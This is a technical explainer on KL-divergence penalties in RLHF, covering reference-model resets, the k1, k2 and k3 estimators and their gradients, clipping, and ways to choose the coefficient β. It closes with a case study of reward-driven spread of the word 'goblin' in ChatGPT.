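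A penalty that measures KL only from the previous round's model limits how much the model changes in each round, but not how much it changes in total. In the biography example, with a reward of 1 for a woman and β = 0.396, the odds of a woman rise 12.5-fold every round if each round reaches its optimum.

| Round | Share of biographies about women | KL from previous round, in nats | KL from original model, in nats |
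|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 92.6% | 0.43 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 0.05 | 2.55 |

The KL from the previous round shrinks towards zero as the model approaches writing only about women. A developer who monitored only that KL would correctly conclude that the model had almost stopped changing, but would not know how much it had already changed.

Two training recipes can use the same KL coefficient, β, but measure KL from different models. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath, the model for which it developed GRPO, with β = 0.04 and a separate reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also runs GRPO with β = 0.04, but measures KL from the model that generated the current batch of answers, because its models start from scratch and have no earlier behaviour to preserve. Without this KL penalty, GRPO's errors grew during training when rewards were sparse.

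DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. It also discarded answers that scored below their group's average if their log-probability per token had fallen too far since the model generated them. DeepSeek says that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that training on mistakes it would no longer make can destabilise the process.

The reference model can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the reference is the SFT model in the first iteration and the previous iteration's model after that. The more often the reference is reset, the more the KL penalty resembles a limit on how fast the model changes rather than on how far it moves from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved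 the true reward, and that leaving more steps between resets gave a better trade-off between KL and that reward.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restraints increasingly conflict. As the model moves away from π0, fewer and fewer models are close to both π0 and the current model π_t. They propose a single penalty, β · [α · D(π‖π0) + (1 − α) · D(π‖π_t)], whose optimum at each step is

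π_{t+1}(x) ∝ π0(x)^α · π_t(x)^(1−α) · exp(r(x)/β)

On a test of helpfulness, a judge model preferred the resulting answers to those of ordinary PPO in 58.5% of comparisons, or 60.4% when the researchers kept PPO's clipping as well. They credit the combined reference, which moves towards better answers as training proceeds. But if the steps settle down, so that π_{t+1} equals π_t, the formula gives

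π(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/(αβ))

This is the usual tilted distribution with a weaker penalty, αβ instead of β. The term for the current model changes the path training takes and the effective strength of the penalty, but not the family of solutions. The improvement over PPO held across a range of KL values, so it probably comes from the path.

### Estimating KL from samples

Training usually estimates the KL penalty from the tokens that the model happened to generate. For a sampled token, let ρ = π0(token)/π(token). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* lists three common estimators, which the researcher John Schulman described in 2020:

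k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Consider again the model that used to reply in French 10% of the time and now does so 50% of the time.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reply (ρ = 1.8) | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| French reply (ρ = 0.2) | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average under the new model | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The true divergence is 0.51 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is not. k3 is k1 plus the term ρ − 1, whose average is zero under the new model. This term cancels much of the noise and keeps every estimate at or above zero.

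An estimator of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model's weights affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each sampled text and how often the model generates that text, and a correct gradient includes both effects. Putting the estimate in the reward captures only the second effect, because training treats the reward as a fixed number. Putting it in the loss captures only the first, because training can't differentiate through sampling.

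For k1, the first effect averages to zero, so omitting it when k1 is in the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. When k1 is in the loss, only this effect remains, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. With k3 in the loss, the expected gradient at each token is that of D(π0‖π) instead of D(π‖π0). With k3 in the reward, it is the gradient of D(π‖π0) minus that of D(π0‖π).

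The next table shows the average push back towards the old model in the French example, measured on the log-odds of French. A negative number means a push further away from the old model.

| Estimator and position | French at 50% | French at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient of D(π‖π0) | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.55 | 0.24 |
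| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.61 |

The counterintuitive last entry results from the large k3 of English replies. When the model replies in French 95% of the time, an English reply is much rarer than it used to be, so its k3 is about 14. Subtracting 14 from that reply's reward teaches the model to reply in English even less often.

### What the choice of estimator does in practice

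Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at all four values of β, as one might expect from the negative entry in the table. With k1 in the loss, training was sometimes unstable, including at three of the four values for Llama. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

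Using k1 in the reward gave better results than GRPO's usual k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues recommend using correct gradients by default.

The case is less clear for preserving behaviour. The reported scores measure accuracy, not similarity to the original model, and D(π0‖π) was lower with k3 in the loss, as k3's gradient would suggest. This direction of the KL divergence penalises the loss of old behaviour most heavily, so a developer who worries about losing rare but useful replies might prefer k3, the "wrong" estimator. The strength of the penalty also differs between the two arrangements at the same β, and a larger β reduced accuracy in both.

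DeepSeek corrected the k3 estimator of KL divergence for V3.2. When used in the loss, k3 pushes up the probability of a sampled token with a weight of ρ, the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it one in 10,000, the weight is 1,000, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. DeepSeek multiplies k3 by π/π_old, where π is the current model and π_old is the model that generated the answer. This ratio adjusts for answers generated by a slightly older version of the model. It also depends on the parameters being trained, so differentiating it restores the missing half of the gradient. The correction works token by token, so it leaves out an early token's effect on divergence later in the text.

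k2 has the opposite character to k3, since its average is wrong but its gradient in the loss is right. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses it for language models that don't write from left to right, where the estimate has to cover the whole text at once. If a text is e^20 times as likely under the reference as under the current model, k3 is about 485 million, while k2 is 200.

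Amini and colleagues reduce noise in KL estimates by comparing next-token distributions exactly, and the same method works for gradients. In a sentiment-control experiment, it made training more stable and more often produced models with the best available trade-offs between reward and KL. DeepSeek also uses exact comparison in V4's distillation stage, because sampled estimates gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. Storing all the probabilities would take too much space with more than ten teachers and a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's final internal vectors and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

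### Clipping the penalty

Some developers reduce noise by clipping each sampled reply's log-ratio to between −τ and τ. This is separate from PPO's clipping, which applies to the ratio against the latest model instead of the reference.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse the trade-off in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. With rewards between 0 and 1, their upper bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ. At β = 0.1, lowering τ from 50 to 10 reduces this factor from 11 to 3. But clipping also changes the objective, and more samples don't correct that.

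Clipping distorts the estimate most for new behaviour. Suppose a model does something 1% of the time that the reference did one time in a million. The log-ratio for those replies is 9.2 and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. Clipping the log-ratio at τ = 5 lowers the estimate to 0.04. If the reference had done it one time in a billion, the estimate would still be 0.04. Clipping therefore weakens the D(π‖π0) penalty where it is most useful, on outputs that the reference would almost never produce.

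### Choosing the coefficient

Most developers choose β by trying several values, but they can instead set a target for the divergence and let β adjust. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) fine-tunes small Llama models with a target of 0.03. β rises by half when the measured KL is more than 20% above the target and falls by a third when it is more than 20% below. β always stays between 0.02 and 0.15, so the target isn't guaranteed. This is close to the constrained problem, except that the developer chooses the divergence target and accepts the resulting reward.

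Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, try to derive β from a game. One player secretly replaces the reference model with a fine-tuned one and collects reward for each output. The other watches the outputs and stops the game once it has enough evidence of the switch. If the watcher accepts a false-alarm rate of a, the best test needs about

log(1/a) / D(π‖π0)

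outputs on average when a is small. This gives KL a practical meaning. Telling the model with 50% women from the original, at 0.65 nats per biography and a false-alarm rate of 5%, takes roughly five biographies. At 0.01 nats, it would take about 300.

The fine-tuner's total reward is the average reward per output times the number of outputs before detection, so the best strategy maximises average reward divided by KL. Harris and colleagues prove that the solution is the tilted distribution with β equal to the maximum ratio. To find β, they train a model at a trial value and check whether its average reward exceeds that value times its KL. If it does, the trial value is too small. Each check halves the range of possible values but requires another training run.

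Harris and colleagues describe the resulting β as depending only on the reward, the prompts and the reference model. However, the reward has to include a margin. For a very small change to the model, the gain in reward is proportional to the change, but the KL is proportional to its square. If any gain counted, the ratio of gain to KL would therefore be highest for a change close to zero. To prevent this, they subtract the reference model's average reward and a margin, which one can read as the smallest improvement worth having. Applying their rule to the biographies shows how much the margin matters.

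| Margin | Resulting β | Share of biographies about women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 0.17 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 77% |

So the method replaces the choice of β with another free choice, which is what improvement would justify retraining. That is still progress if a developer finds the new choice easier to make.

Harris and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, rewarding longer continuations of "Once upon a time" and using another model to judge their coherence. The method found compromises between length and coherence near the point where coherence began to fall sharply. A search over exponentially spaced values of β, with the same number of training runs, often gave results nearer the extremes. This evidence is preliminary because the test used one prompt and a simple reward.

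They also tested whether a watcher could catch a company that secretly serves a wordier model to charge for more tokens. The watcher trained its own version of the suspected model and used it for the test. It needed about one output to detect the modified Qwen model and four to seven for the Llama models.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's increasing use of the word "goblin", which OpenAI described in April 2026, is a well-documented case of collateral change in a deployed model. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

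Mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creature words.

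OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet during training, creature words rose by nearly the same relative proportion when those instructions were absent. Later training probably spread the habit, because OpenAI had reused some of the models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

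OpenAI doesn't mention a KL penalty, so the case illustrates the problem but can't show whether a penalty would have prevented it. An ordinary one might not have been enough. Under the Nerdy personality, the reward favoured goblins, so even the KL-minimal solution would have had more of them. A KL term on prompts without that personality would have penalised the spread of goblins to those prompts, but only slightly. If one reply in 1,000 mentioned goblins and the rate rose by 175%, the divergence would be only about 0.001 nats per reply. And once goblins were in the fine-tuning data, a reference model trained on that data would already have had the habit.

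OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.
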